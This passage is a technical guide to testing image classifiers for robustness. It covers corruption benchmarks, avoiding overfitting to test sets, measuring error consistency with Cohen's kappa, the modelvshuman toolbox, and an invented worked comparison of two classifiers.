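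Networks also differ in input size. The *imagenet testbed*, a public collection of evaluation code, registers each model with its own resize and crop sizes. Using the sizes from a model's training is reasonable, but trying several and keeping the one with the best test score tunes the model to the test. If two models use different sizes, a second run at a common size shows how much the choice affects their scores.

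Hendrycks and Dietterich strongly prefer that testers use their stored JPEG files rather than generate the corruptions themselves, so that everyone tests on identical images. All the stored images, including those with "Gaussian noise", also have slight damage from light JPEG compression, which newly generated images would lack.

When a model classifies images by comparing them with captions, the captions are part of the classifier. Testers should choose them using ordinary photographs outside the test sets, keep them the same in every test, and print them in the report. A caption such as "a drawing of a violin" gives the model information about the image's style that an ordinary classifier doesn't get, so scores with such captions should go in a separate row.

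The first step is to run the model on the clean validation set. If a standard ResNet-50 doesn't score about 76% accuracy, the fault is probably in the image preparation or the label order.

### Choosing the test before the model

Suppose a team trains 20 equally good versions of a network and tests each on 5,000 images. If the errors are independent, chance alone will put the best score about 1.9 standard errors above the average, which is 1.3 percentage points here. The gap is smaller when every version is tested on the same images, because some of the errors are shared. If the team publishes only the best score, it will report a gain that doesn't exist.

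Testers can avoid fitting a model to the tests by writing down the tests, subsets, image sizes, prompts and scores first, then choosing between versions of the model using other data. ImageNet-C has four extra corruption types for this purpose: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and altered colour saturation. The cue-conflict set has no extra images, so anyone who tunes a network for shape bias needs to make new ones.

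Networks that are more accurate on clean images tend to make fewer errors on corrupted images too, so if one network has 76% clean accuracy and another has 81%, that difference may explain most of the gap in their mCE. The best solution is to train both to the same clean accuracy, as Mummadi and colleagues did with their six networks. Stopping the better network's training early would also equalise them, but a half-trained network may differ in other ways. If the accuracies can't be matched, the next best option is to report effective robustness next to the raw scores.

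### Whether two classifiers fail on the same images

Two classifiers with 75% accuracy may make errors on the same quarter of the images or on entirely different ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to measure this overlap. Both classifiers, or a classifier and a person, must classify the same images. They count as agreeing on an image if both are right or both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ.

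If the accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and errors are independent, the expected agreement is

$$c_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

and error consistency is the observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ corrected for this, using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Take 200 images, with accuracies of 80% and 70%:

| | Second right | Second wrong |
|---|---|---|
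| **First right** | 125 | 35 |
| **First wrong** | 15 | 25 |

The two classifiers are both right or both wrong on 150 of the 200 images, so $c_{\text{obs}}=0.75$. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.34. Independent errors would give a kappa of 0. Both classifiers fail on 25 images, compared with 12 if their errors were independent, so using one to check the other would catch fewer mistakes than their accuracies suggest.

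Kappa can be at most 0.74 here, because accuracies that differ by 10 points limit agreement to 90%. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) shows that unequal accuracies limit kappa in this way and that kappa becomes unreliable near 0% or 100% accuracy. If one classifier is always right, kappa is 0 whatever the other does. When the accuracies are equal, kappa is the share of outcomes that one classifier would have to copy from the other, answering independently on the rest, to produce the observed agreement.

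The measure is also noisy. In the example, its 95% interval extends about 0.14 either way with 200 images and 0.06 with 1,000. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 images per classifier, with accuracy near 75% and no higher than 90%.

### The model-vs-human toolbox

*modelvshuman* is a Python package for comparing classifiers with people. It accompanies the 2021 paper by Geirhos and colleagues, who collected 85,120 answers from 90 people in a laboratory. The 17 datasets include sketches, stylised images, edge drawings, silhouettes and the cue-conflict images, plus 12 kinds of distortion such as noise, blur and rotation. Several people saw the same images, so consistency can be measured between people as well as between people and a model. The package runs PyTorch and TensorFlow models and produces a report with plots. It computes a model's accuracy, the squared difference between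 its accuracy and people's, and its raw agreement and error consistency with people.

A more accurate model doesn't always make more human-like errors. In the package's published results, a ViT-L trained on 14 million images averages 73.3% accuracy over the datasets, and ResNet-50 averages 55.9%. Their error consistency with people is almost the same, at 0.206 for the ViT-L and 0.208 for ResNet-50.

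The package ranks models by all three comparisons with people, and small differences in rank mean little. Klein and colleagues resampled the human and model answers for the 52 models in the 2021 paper and found that every model's interval for error consistency overlapped with its neighbours'. The resampled rankings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.88 with the original, which corresponds to a 94% chance that two models keep their order, not the 88% they give. People still agreed with each other more than models agreed with people, but part of that gap is expected because people's accuracies are closer to each other's, which allows a higher kappa.

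The package seems to get little maintenance. Ecosyste.ms lists the last code change as 17 April 2025, and an automatic check in August 2025 found no commits or issue activity in the previous 90 days. The installation instructions call for Python 3.8, which Python's developers stopped supporting in October 2024. Testers will probably need to update some dependencies, but the images and human answers remain useful without the code.

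### A worked comparison

In this invented example, a company wants an app that names objects through a phone's camera and has two candidate classifiers. P was trained on ImageNet, and Q was trained on web pictures, about 8% of which were renditions. The testers fix the subsets described above, run AlexNet on them, and use each candidate to classify about 766,000 images, 4% of the number in the full sets.

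| Invented results | P | Q | Q minus P, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80.2% | 80.0% | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| mCE (lower is better) | 52 | 58 | 5 to 7 |
| mFR (lower is better) | 38 | 31 | −10 to −4 |
| ImageNet-R accuracy | 48% | 55% | 6.4 to 7.6 |
| Shape bias | 30% | 36% | −2 to 14 |
| Cue accuracy | 62% | 60% | −5 to 1 |

The testers computed the interval for shape bias by resampling the source pictures. If they had treated the images as independent, the interval would have been 1 to 11, and they would have reported a difference that the data don't support. "Q wins three tests out of four" would be a poor summary, because one of those wins is this uncertain difference and Q's training data included renditions.

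A phone moves, so the testers should next look at the separate flip rates. If Q's lead comes from translation, rotation, tilt and scale, Q is probably the better choice for the app. For a fixed camera in poor light, P's lower error on corrupted images would matter more. A fair report could read:

> P and Q have the same clean accuracy (80%). P makes fewer errors on corrupted photographs (mCE 52 against 58), but Q's predictions are more stable under small changes (mFR 31 against 38). Both differences are larger than the sampling error. Q also recognises more renditions (55% against 48% on ImageNet-R), but its training data contained many renditions, so this isn't evidence that it generalises better to unseen styles. The difference in shape bias (30% against 36%) is within the sampling error.

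These sentences should come with the table of intervals, the file lists, the image sizes and any prompts, so that someone else can repeat the test.
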